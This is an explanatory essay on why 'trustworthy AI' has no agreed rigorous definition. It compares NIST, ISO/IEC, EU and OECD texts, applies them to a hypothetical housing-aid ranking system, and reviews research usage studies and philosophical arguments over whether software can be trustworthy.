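# Trustworthy AI: why it has no single rigorous definition, and how standards bodies seek agreement through consultation

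## What a definition of trustworthy AI is for, and who writes one

Governments, companies and standards bodies use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence systems that people would be right to rely on. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2018, when the European Commission announced an AI strategy and asked an expert group to write ethical guidelines. The phrase has since appeared in American federal guidance, international standards work and the opening article of the European Union's AI Act.

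Most documents that use the term "trustworthy AI" list properties that a trustworthy system should have, such as safety, fairness and privacy. The lists overlap a good deal, but there is less agreement on what the properties mean. Gadekallu and colleagues conclude that nobody has produced a definition that everyone accepts. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared guidance from the United States and four of its close allies and reached much the same conclusion. It noted that even within the US government, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense use ethics frameworks that do not align well.

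The gap matters more as AI moves into places where failures hurt people. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a US government concept note, Sheh and Stanley (2026) write that operators in these settings can adopt AI only if the systems are "worthy of trust". An operator who accepts this will want a way to tell whether a system meets that condition.

### Trust and trustworthiness

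A driver takes her car to the garage her neighbours recommend. She trusts the mechanic, meaning she is willing to rely on him, but whether he is trustworthy depends on how he does the work. If he skips the brake check, her trust is misplaced, and her confidence in him gives her no warning before the brakes fail. A careful mechanic who opened last month may be trustworthy and still have no customers.

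So trust is a fact about the person who relies, and a survey can measure it. Trustworthiness is a fact about whoever or whatever she relies on, and a survey of customers is a poor guide to it. Writing about AI often runs the two together. Gadekallu and colleagues, for instance, give the main aim of trustworthy AI as inducing trust, so that more people use AI services. A good advertising campaign could achieve that. A better aim is to bring the two into line, so that people rely on the systems that deserve it and hold back from the rest. This requires some account of what deserving it consists of, which is harder to give for software than for a mechanic. (Some philosophers doubt that the word applies to software at all.)

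### What a rigorous definition would have to do

In August 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2020) opened a series of workshops with a speech proposing seven building blocks of trustworthy AI: accuracy, safety, reliability, resilience, avoidance of bias, explainability and privacy. NIST rejected "We'll know it when we see it" as a definition and called for measurements, standards and evaluations for each building block.

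A rigorous definition of trustworthy AI has to state the conditions a system must meet and tie each one to something an assessor can measure. It also has to be precise enough that two competent assessors with the same evidence reach the same verdict. Many definitions that look precise fail this last requirement.

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 households apply for 200 places in a housing aid programme. Caseworkers cannot study every application in depth, so the city considers buying an AI system that would read each one, estimate how likely the household is to lose its home within a year, and rank the applicants by that risk. The top 200 households would get aid, while the household ranked 201st would get none.

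Before buying the system, the city asks two assessors whether it is reliable. Both have the same test results. The vendor ran the system on 1,000 applications from an earlier year, before the programme existed, and the city knows that 150 of those households later lost their homes. The system placed 90 of the 150 in its top 200, and it gave the same file the same score every time. One assessor takes reliability to mean consistency and passes the system. The other takes it to mean finding the households in danger and fails the system because it missed 60 of them. Neither assessor has made a mistake, because "reliable" can have either meaning.

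Suppose the city then rewrites the requirement so that, in a test on past applicants, the top fifth of the ranking must contain at least 70% of the households that later lost their homes. The system placed 90 of those 150 households in the top fifth, or 60%, so both assessors now fail it. A rigorous definition like this one can produce consistent verdicts and still measure the wrong thing. People could dispute the requirement because the data don't show why the threshold should be 70% rather than 55%, or why losing a home is the right measure of need when overcrowding or illness might matter as much.

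Whoever writes a definition therefore has to make it precise and get people to agree that the precise version captures what they care about. These goals conflict, because agreement is often easiest to get while the wording is loose enough for everyone to read their own view into it.

CSET says NIST defined its characteristics of trustworthy AI "rigorously". That is fair if "rigorously" means "in careful wording". The test of two assessors is stricter, and NIST's framework sets no pass marks like those that ended the disagreement over the housing system.

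Several groups would gain from a definition that did pass. The city could compare rival products on the same terms. At present, each vendor can advertise its own idea of reliability. The family in place 201 would have firmer grounds for a complaint. A regulator who bans a system may have to defend the decision in court, and needs more than a bad impression to support it. Developers want to know what to build and when they have finished, and would prefer every customer to have the same requirements. The European Commission makes a similar commercial case for European standards written to support EU law, which it says help businesses show that they comply, lower their costs and support consumer trust (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

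There is still a case for waiting to define trustworthy AI. In the 2020 speech, NIST warned that elaborate assessment schemes introduced too early may waste resources and create "ill-placed user confidence". A seal of approval raises trust even if the test behind it measures nothing useful, so a premature definition could leave people worse off than admitting that none exists.

### The documents and their force

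A city official who went looking for a definition today would come across four kinds of document.

| Kind of document | What it contains | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based document | Values or principles that AI should respect, without tests for meeting them | None in law; a signatory that ignores it risks its reputation | The EU expert group's ethics guidelines of 2019 |
| Voluntary standard or guidance | Agreed terms, requirements or methods | None, unless a law or contract requires it | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) |
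| Harmonised standard | Technical requirements that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but following it gives a presumption of compliance with the law once the EU's Official Journal cites it | EN 18286:2026, on quality management |
| Law | Duties, prohibitions and penalties | Binding | The EU's AI Act |

A voluntary framework can easily become binding. If the city writes the AI RMF, which is voluntary, into its purchase contract, the vendor has to follow it.

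Companies do not have to follow harmonised standards, but authorities presume that a system which conforms to one meets the corresponding legal requirements. A company that takes another route has to demonstrate compliance itself. The presumption applies only once the standard has been cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the finished standard against the AI Act, and puts it forward for citation only if it accurately reflects the law.

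This process has barely begun under the AI Act. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026 on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its author updated that same month, describes EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard so far, with the rest still in development. The standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, which is useful but concerns how the housing vendor runs its business. An assessor could probably work through all of it without deciding whether 60 missed households out of 150 is too many.

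In Europe, the housing system would need an answer to that sort of question. The AI Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential public assistance. According to the European Parliament note, the rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027.

Readers also can't reliably judge a document's force by whether a standards body published it. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned report from the European standards bodies that will explain how the harmonised standards fit together. The report will contain no requirements, and following it will give no presumption of conformity.

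### The bodies that write them

Six bodies come up repeatedly in this field. They differ most in who has the final say over a text.

NIST, the US Department of Commerce agency best known for the science of measurement, writes its own definition. It released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 after public consultation, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the document as intended for voluntary use. Outsiders can comment on NIST's drafts but not vote on them. The agency also answers to the US government. NIST notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework.

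NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use instead of AI. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. Outside government, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but in federal documents it now also covers ordinary software like the housing vendor's.

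ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run together since 2017. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), lists AI trustworthiness as part of its programme. SC 42 decides by vote. Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body, and these bodies represent governments and publics with very different ideas of what AI should respect. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating countries at the parent committee's meeting in São Paulo in May 2026, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Other organisations can follow the work as liaisons, without a vote. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among them.

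CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European counterpart to SC 42, a joint committee of two standards organisations whose members are again national bodies that vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the committee's job is to adopt suitable international standards, including those from SC 42, and to write others that support EU legislation and values. Neither parent organisation is part of government, but the European Commission requests harmonised standards and reviews the results, which limits the committee's independence.

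A company that wants to take part in either committee's work normally starts at the national level. In Luxembourg, for example, ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) invites local firms to join a national committee that gives them access to both JTC 21 and SC 42. The housing vendor could take that route, and a tenants' association could too, in principle, if it had the time.

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also puts its standards to a vote, but the voters are its own members, not national delegations. Gadekallu and colleagues describe its approach to trustworthy AI as an engineering one.

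The member governments of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of principles for AI in 2019 and updated it in 2024. They agreed on the principles among themselves and are not legally bound by them.

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI had the least formal power of the six, because it advised the Commission, which was free to ignore it. The Commission appointed more than 50 members from a range of fields. They took public feedback through an online forum called the AI Alliance before publishing their ethics guidelines in 2019. Gadekallu and colleagues write that, apart from the group's meetings, most of the process behind the guidelines was not public.

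## How the published definitions differ

ISO/IEC, NIST, the EU's expert group and the OECD have each published an account of what makes AI trustworthy. The four texts share many terms but take different forms. ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022) defines the term by whether a system meets people's expectations. NIST's AI RMF lists characteristics of trustworthy AI. The EU group also gives a list, but adds the condition that the system be lawful. The OECD wrote principles for the people and organisations that build and run AI.

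| Text | Current edition | Core of the text |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | 2022 | A trustworthy system can meet stakeholders' expectations, and someone can verify that it does |
| NIST's AI RMF 1.0 | January 2023 | Seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; transparent and accountable; interpretable and explainable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
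| EU expert group's ethics guidelines | 2019 | Trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. Seven requirements: human agency and oversight; robust and safe technology; privacy and sound handling of data; transparency; fairness, including diversity and the avoidance of discrimination; the well-being of society and the environment; accountability |
| OECD AI principles | 2019, updated 2024 | Five principles: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability |

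Some of this wording may change soon. BSI, the British standards body, lists the ISO/IEC vocabulary as current but under review, and ANSI, its American counterpart, shows no amendments so far. NIST is seeking comments on a draft successor to the AI RMF, and the January 2023 list stands until the agency finishes the successor.

### Meeting expectations

ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition applies to information technology in general, including data and organisations as well as products. "Verifiable" means that the property can be measured or demonstrated with objective evidence. Which characteristics matter depends on the sector, the product and the technology. This flexibility is useful because a film recommender and a system that ranks families for housing aid should not have to pass the same tests.

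The notes to the definition give 15 examples of characteristics, including accuracy, reliability, safety and usability, but not fairness or explainability. The list is open, so a stakeholder who expects fairness can still raise it, but an assessor has no duty to do so if nobody else does.

The main difficulty is deciding whose expectations count. A police force that buys spyware expects it to copy messages from a phone without the owner noticing, and the vendor can demonstrate that it does. The phone's owner is also a stakeholder, with different expectations, and neither the definition nor its notes contain a rule for choosing between them. Low expectations are also a problem because a bad system can meet them, for example when years of bad service have taught applicants to expect little from a housing office.

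ISO/IEC leave the judgement to the stakeholders and aim to help them by giving everyone the same terms, but they only partly managed this. The drafters took the characteristics from earlier ISO and IEC documents, and where fields used a word differently, they sometimes kept both definitions. Five of the 15 characteristics, including reliability and transparency, have two definitions each. "Integrity" can mean that nobody has altered the data without permission, or that the data are accurate and complete. A database full of typing errors that nobody has changed since they were entered would meet only the first definition.

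Definitions also differ between documents from the same organisations. The web page *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* lists three ISO/IEC definitions of "autonomy". Software that ranked housing applications for months without human help would be autonomous under the definition from a report on software testing, but not under the one in ISO/IEC 22989, which requires a system to be able to change its own goal or intended domain of use.

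### Meeting a list

ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness in terms of stakeholders' expectations, while NIST lists seven characteristics. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) observe in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* that NIST in effect defines trustworthy AI by these characteristics. One clear advantage of this approach is that an assessor who works from the list has to consider fairness and explainability even if no stakeholder has mentioned them.

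The two approaches are closer than they look. NIST introduces its list by saying that trustworthy systems often have to respond to "a multiplicity of criteria that are of value to interested parties". In other words, NIST consulted those parties and listed what it took them to value. It also borrowed some definitions from ISO/IEC, as Probasco and colleagues point out. For example, a reliable item is one able "to perform as required without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. The two assessors who disagreed about the housing system could both accept this definition and still disagree about what the city required.

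Several entries on the list call for improvement without setting a required level. "Privacy-enhanced" does not specify what the system's privacy should be better than. Harmful bias has to be "managed", which could mean removed, reduced or documented. The AI RMF leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so two organisations can both follow it and accept very different systems.

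The framework also gives no formula for combining the characteristics. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, and describes trustworthiness as a matter of degree, only as strong as the weakest characteristic. But an assessor would need a common scale to find the weakest. It is not obvious whether missing 60 households out of 150 is worse than sending a rejected family no explanation. Improving one characteristic can also make another worse.

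Lists also tend to change as people repeat them. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, leaves out "resilient" and "interpretable" in its one-sentence summary of the characteristics. A buyer who relied on that summary might not ask whether the system can recover from an attack.

### Adding the law

The EU expert group's guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Each component is necessary but not sufficient, so a system that breaks the law cannot be trustworthy, however accurate it is. The guidelines' seven requirements specify what the ethical and robust components involve.

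Including lawfulness in the definition has a practical benefit, because courts can settle disputes about it. It also makes a system's trustworthiness depend on where and when it is assessed. A face recognition system could be trustworthy in one country but not in another, or stop being trustworthy when a parliament passes a ban, even if the system itself has not changed. The guidelines do not explain how to check lawfulness and leave that to existing law. For the seven requirements, the group published a list of questions that organisations can use to assess themselves, but it set no pass mark.

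The OECD principles describe how people and organisations should behave to be responsible stewards of trustworthy AI, but they do not strictly define the term. The principle on the rule of law and human rights covers lawfulness. Under the robustness principle, systems should function "appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks, and most disputes about a real system would be about those two words.

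The 2024 update to the OECD principles made some of the text more specific, calling for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also mentions misinformation and gives more prominence to the environment. The United States is an OECD member and adheres to the principles, but a year later the White House told NIST to remove misinformation and climate change from the AI RMF. The texts could therefore diverge even among governments that adhere to the same principles.

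All four definitions include privacy, safety, security, transparency and accountability in some form, but they differ on other properties. The EU group's seven requirements include human control over the system, and ISO/IEC list the related property of "controllability", but NIST's AI RMF does not list human control separately. The EU and OECD texts both treat the environment as a separate concern, while the AI RMF includes it in its definition of safety. Only the ISO/IEC vocabulary gives usability as an example.

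### Three verdicts on the housing system

The city's rule that the top fifth must contain 70% of the households in danger does not come from any of these texts, so it is best to set that rule aside here and add some detail to the case.

The system's top 200 included 90 of the 150 households in danger, while a lottery would have found about 30. Suppose caseworkers who skimmed the same 1,000 files found 70, and the housing department's tender required the software to find more. Suppose also that 50 of the 150 households included a disabled person. The system found 20 of those 50 (40%) and 70 of the other 100 (70%). The vendor has reported this gap and promised to work on it. The city plans to send out decisions based on the ranking without a caseworker checking them, and a rejected family will receive its rank but no reasons.

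Under the ISO/IEC definition, whether a system is trustworthy depends on whom the assessor asks. The department expected the software to beat its caseworkers. It did, by 90 households to 70, and anyone can repeat the test, so the system is trustworthy for the department. Rejected families might expect a reason they can understand and challenge, and disabled applicants might expect the same chance of being found as everyone else. The test results and the letters show that the system meets neither expectation. An assessor could insist on satisfying every stakeholder, but the 800 families without aid and the department with a fixed budget may never expect the same thing.

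Applying NIST's list produces a profile of the system, which does well on validity against the caseworkers and badly on explainability. On fairness, one assessor could say that the vendor has managed the bias by measuring it, reporting it and starting work on it. Another could say that the bias is not managed until the gap of 30 percentage points shrinks. Even if they agreed on every entry, the AI RMF would not settle whether the profile as a whole is good enough, so the city would have to decide.

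The system would probably fail under the EU guidelines because it sends out decisions without a human check, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for human agency and oversight. It may also be unlawful, since EU data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, with some exceptions, and the gap for disabled applicants could amount to discrimination. A defender could still argue that the head of the housing department provides the required oversight by being able to switch the system off. The guidelines accept several kinds of oversight, including one in which a person keeps overall command of when and how to use the system.

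The same evidence therefore gives a pass for one stakeholder under ISO/IEC, no overall verdict under NIST and a probable fail under the EU guidelines. These results differ partly because the texts cover different things. If the city had caseworkers review all 800 refusals, the EU verdict could improve even though the software would be the same. The department's verdict under ISO/IEC would not change, because the department never expected a review.

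### The same words in research

The definitions also depend on researchers, who have to invent the tests for each characteristic. If researchers use the words differently, a policymaker may think a problem is getting attention when it is not. Probasco and colleagues named this risk after Inigo Montoya, who tells a companion in *The Princess Bride* that he keeps misusing a word.

The researchers chose 13 keywords, 12 from the AI RMF plus "trust". They left out "valid" and "accurate" because almost any AI paper might use them. They searched the titles and abstracts of 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 and found at least one keyword in 322,209 of them, about 14%. They then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all, to see what the keywords meant there.

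| Keyword | Use in NIST's sense | Other common use |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The vast majority | Few |
| Resilience | Two-thirds | Using AI to make other things resilient, such as supply chains |
| Reliability | More than half | Using AI to make other things reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
| Safety | About half | Using AI to make other activities safer, such as construction |
| Security | A minority | Using AI for cybersecurity, or passing mentions of topics such as food security |
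| Bias | About a third, on racial or gender bias | Technical parts of an algorithm |

For "bias", the table uses the study's detailed count. The study's summary describes the split as even, but nearly two-thirds of the 50 abstracts used the word in a technical sense. They referred to the "weights and biases" that a neural network adjusts as it learns, or to "inductive bias", the assumptions that let an algorithm generalise from examples. NIST's definition also allows for this harmless meaning, though it focuses on harm to people. If these 50 papers are typical, a minister who counted papers on bias to estimate how much research addresses discrimination would get about three times the true figure. They may not be typical, because highly cited papers are an unusual group.

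Experts in the same field can define the same word differently. NIST uses "explainability" for an account of how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means in context. Probasco and colleagues found that Amazon's definitions are nearly the reverse, and that some researchers treat the two words as synonyms. A city that asks for an explainable system in NIST's sense could therefore receive something different from a vendor that follows Amazon's usage.

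*Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) extends the same three researchers' analysis of the 322,209 papers to ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The terms accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency appeared consistently in the policy documents. Researchers' priorities looked different. In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability in the title or abstract, while only 276 mentioned accountability, one of the most frequent terms in the policy documents.

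Raw counts somewhat exaggerate the neglect of accountability, since researchers in any field use "reliable" to praise their own results. The content of the accountability papers is stronger evidence, because most of the highly cited ones discussed the concept or its importance without proposing a way to achieve it. A city that wanted to test a vendor's accountability would find less to draw on than one that wanted to test its reliability.

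In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined work by researchers who study the subject directly. They searched the proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 to 2025 and found 241 articles that used the word "trustworthiness". They kept 43 that did more than mention it in passing.

Mehrotra and colleagues sorted the ways the articles they reviewed understood trustworthiness into seven themes. Some articles based it on transparency, and others on proven reliability, whether or not anyone could see inside the system. Others based it on audits, on fairness and respect for users' wishes, or on the institutions around the system. One group examined how far people treat software as if it were a person, and another adopted existing models of trust between people, or the NIST and ISO definitions. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that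 trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it.

The emphasis in these articles is almost the opposite of that in AI research at large. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 articles, while reliability and safety came up in three each. Compared with the CSET figures, these counts suggest that two research communities work on different halves of NIST's list, with engineers publishing on reliability and robustness and ethicists on transparency and accountability. The comparison is rough because one study counted words in abstracts and the other coded whole articles from only two conferences.

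More worryingly, 34 of the 43 articles did not explicitly verify or validate their claims about trustworthiness. Of the nine that did, five used a survey, the most common method. Surveys measure trust rather than trustworthiness, and Mehrotra and colleagues criticise the field for confusing the two. ISO/IEC includes verification in its definition of trustworthiness, so most of these articles fall short of that standard.

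Three of the review's researchers independently classified a quarter of the articles and measured their agreement using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their score rose from 0.62 to 0.91 after about two months of discussing their differences and revising the categories. They were classifying articles, not AI systems, but the result gives some reason to think that assessors can come to agree if they have time to work out what their terms mean. Reaching agreement took this much effort even though the three were colleagues with no money at stake.

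### Whether the differences matter

Toney-Wails and colleagues write that the differences between documents "do not represent substantial disagreements" about the common principles, and that governments could overcome them. But CSET's *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*, which covers the same five countries, warns that differences in their definitions could substantially affect trade, international norms and interoperability, here meaning whether a system that satisfies one country's guidance can be used in another without extra work. Both conclusions come from the same research team, so they are best read as two judgements on similar evidence.

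The five governments' definitions can reasonably be read as broadly agreeing. All five governments want a human to answer for harm that an AI system causes, and want people to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The definitions differ mostly because one country includes something that the others leave out. For example, only the United States mentions intellectual property alongside privacy, but this does not mean that Japan opposes protecting it.

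However, the choice of countries made agreement likely. The researchers started from close allies of the United States, partly to inform American diplomacy, and all five countries they chose had already adhered to the OECD principles. France and Germany were shortlisted but not chosen, and China was never a candidate. Broad agreement among these five is weak evidence that a committee like SC 42, where China, Russia and Saudi Arabia can also vote, would agree.

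The countries' documents also agree less on the details. CSET broke the six common terms down into 18 more specific principles and marked which countries' documents contained each. Only two principles appear in all five countries' documents: a risk management approach to security, and disclosure that a system uses AI. Five principles appear in just one country's documents.

The housing vendor would face different expectations if it sold the same product in all five jurisdictions. British guidance says that people should be able to discuss a decision with "a competent human being" and asks developers to consider children and other vulnerable groups when preparing explanations. In Canada, the vendor would also have to explain the training data, and an applicant for government resources has a right to an impartial decision, reasons and a hearing. Australia's principles list the public among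 the audiences for an explanation and raise the possibility of compensation for people harmed by an AI system. Japanese guidance leaves explanations to be worked out case by case.

Definitions of fairness also differ. The other four countries define it partly through discrimination, so the gap between disabled and other applicants would be central there. The Canadian documents rely on procedural fairness, which concerns how officials reach a decision. A Canadian assessor working only from them might spend more time on the lack of reasons in the letters than on the gap between 40% and 70%.

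Despite these differences, the vendor could satisfy all five sets of guidance with one product by following the strictest rule on each point. This would cost money, and a large company could absorb the expense more easily than a small one. Neither study measured that expense. Both compared documents and did not track products across borders, so CSET's warning that the differences "could" affect trade is plausible but untested.

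On balance, the finding of broad agreement is enough to support a joint declaration, but it is much less help to a vendor or buyer who needs to know what to put in the letter to a rejected family. CSET recommends that governments turn their shared sentiments into specific agreements, starting where they are unanimous. Disclosure would be a natural place to start, but Canada exempts systems whose effects are brief and reversible, so the five governments would first have to agree on which systems the duty to disclose covers.

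## Whether an AI system can be trustworthy at all

Published definitions disagree about what makes an AI system trustworthy, but most assume that a system can be. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, rejected that assumption in the week the group's guidelines came out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* carries extracts from his op-ed, in which he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If he is right, standards bodies can improve their software tests, but those tests will still measure something other than trustworthiness.

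### Trust and reliance

In a broad sense, trust is a willingness to rely on someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers who study the subject define it more narrowly, as reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what that element is.

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance. To trust people, in her account, is to depend on their goodwill while accepting that they could do harm. She describes a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy their food there, and they may count on new security guards to scare other shoppers out of tampering with it. They are then relying on the other shoppers' fear rather than trusting them.

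Trust and reliance also fail in different ways. Baier writes that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The philosopher Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Software, too, seems able to disappoint people but not to let them down. A family that loses its home after the housing system ranked it 600th might feel betrayed by the city, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by a ranking program.

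The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes well-known problems with Baier's account. People trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and a con artist relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Some philosophers therefore replace goodwill with a moral commitment. Others ignore motives and treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low. On this last view, trusting software isn't puzzling, so anyone who thinks AI cannot be trustworthy has to explain why the view is wrong.

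### The argument that AI cannot be trustworthy

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives the fullest version of the case against the phrase. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Only something that people can trust can be worthy of trust.
2. To trust B to do something, A must have confidence in B, believe that B is competent and be vulnerable to what B does. It must also be possible for B to betray A, and A must expect B to act out of goodwill or a commitment to their relationship.
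3. An AI system can meet the conditions on confidence, competence and vulnerability.
4. It cannot betray anyone or act out of goodwill, because it feels nothing. It cannot have the right kind of commitment either, because it is not morally responsible for what it does.
5. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, and it cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The obvious target is step 2, which rules out the view that trust is a prediction based on someone's record. Ryan defends this step with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will behave, but few people would call him trustworthy. The example is a good reason to think that motives matter when we judge people, but it is weaker evidence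 about things that have no motives.

Step 2 also relies on betrayal more than Baier did. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the literature ignores her middle case, in which someone is let down without being betrayed. That case may apply to machines. Ryan discusses a thought experiment by Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light when his wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down by the robot, but that it would be unfair to accuse it of betrayal. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. Taken literally, Baier's sentence would allow it to be ordinary trust, although people also say their car has let them down when they mean only that it broke.

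In step 4, the point about responsibility is stronger than the point about feelings. Ryan accepts that people can trust companies, which have no feelings of their own but can answer for their actions. A court can order the housing vendor to compensate a family, but an order against the program would achieve nothing. Ryan worries that calling software trustworthy will make it easier for its makers to blame it, like a carmaker who says that a self-driving car decided on its own to crash. The worry is reasonable, though a law that says who is liable would probably do more to prevent this than a change of vocabulary.

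In 2020, Ryan was writing about systems built for specific tasks and regarded more general ones as speculative. The leading models now handle a very wide range of tasks, but that does not by itself give them goodwill or make them answerable in court. If his argument is sound, it applies to them too.

He proposes talking about "reliable AI" and asking for trustworthiness only from the organisations and people involved. Changing the term would not save a standards body much work. Software that overlooks disabled applicants at the same rate every year is reliable in one sense, so the drafters would still need to list what a system should be reliable at, and they would soon have to include fairness and privacy again.

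### Obligations without a mind

Simion and Kelp (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that trustworthiness does not require a motive such as goodwill. People ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no even though the car has no goodwill. They conclude that the usual accounts of trustworthiness are modelled too closely on human psychology. In their account, something is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and an AI system's obligations come from its functions.

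A function can come from design or from history. A knife's design function is whatever its maker intended. Its historical function is to cut, because earlier knives cut things, people benefited, and this helps explain why knives still exist. Hearts, which nobody designed, have the function of pumping blood for the same sort of reason. When design and history conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to history. They imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose flawed design stops it recognising even the simplest tumours. The system does everything its design requires, but such systems exist because they find tumours, so on their view it is less trustworthy than a rival that finds them.

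This account also addresses Simion and Kelp's complaint that documents like the EU guidelines list properties without explaining why some are included and others left out. They argue that a property belongs on the list for a particular system if the system needs it to meet its obligations. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may not have to be explainable to patients who could not follow the explanation. The housing system looks more like the credit scorer, since a family needs a reason before it can challenge a refusal.

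However, products survive for many reasons. If housing departments keep buying ranking software because it saves staff time, then saving staff time may be its historical function, and a fast but inaccurate product could meet its obligations. Simion and Kelp say that AI should be safe and just "insofar as" this is part of functioning properly in the historical sense. That offers little protection to disabled applicants if unfair products sell as well as fair ones. A new kind of system has no history, so only its designers' intentions are left, which were the problem in the tumour example.

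The account also sets no fixed threshold for trustworthiness. Context determines how dependable something must be before people can truthfully call it trustworthy. Simion and Kelp note that a doctor's patients and a hospital's stakeholders may have different tasks in mind when they judge whether she is trustworthy. Two assessors in different settings could therefore disagree about whether the same system is trustworthy, and both be right. The account may accurately describe how people use the word, but it is not a rigorous definition.

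Four philosophers published comments on the account, and Kelp and Simion have since replied. One comment, *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), requires the technology to be reliable and the people and other agents involved with it to be trustworthy. This is close to Ryan's remedy but keeps the phrase "trustworthy AI".

### The people behind the system

Someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse could be said to trust the people who built and maintain it. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, surveys several philosophers who think that trust in AI works like this. Joanna Bryson, for example, argues that complexity does not excuse a software company from answering for its products. Institutions are complex too, but they often keep records of who did what and why.

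Others reply that the traditional idea of trust is too narrow. Freiman cites Braun, Bleher and Hummel, who point out that people trust prostheses and guide dogs. Guide dogs are a difficult case for Ryan's argument because, although they may well have goodwill towards their owners, nobody could hold them morally responsible for a mistake.

Those who would place trust in people rather than in AI systems still have to say which people. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, found that AI guidelines differ on this. The Asilomar AI Principles mention trust among AI researchers and developers, which does little for people affected by AI, such as a family waiting for housing. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis adds the companies that control platforms, regulators and the stories people tell about the technology to the possible objects of trust. Freiman describes the work of Rieder,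 Simon and Wong, who would extend trust only to the democratic and political culture around AI products and are sceptical of attempts to sell trustworthiness as a ready-made label.

All this makes trust in a single program depend on a large part of society, including a political culture that an assessor cannot quickly inspect. The philosopher Onora O'Neill offers more practical advice, which is to ask who is trustworthy and in what respect. Her advice fits the usual form of trust described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, in which A trusts B to do X. It also fits Baier's example of a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. He may mean well and be safe with the children, but the parents did not trust him with the decorating.

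O'Neill's advice replaces one vague question about the housing system with several smaller ones. Can the software find families who are about to lose their homes? Does the vendor report its test results honestly? Will the housing department correct a mistake when someone points it out? Each question needs different evidence, and the answers may differ, since an honest vendor can sell software that works poorly.

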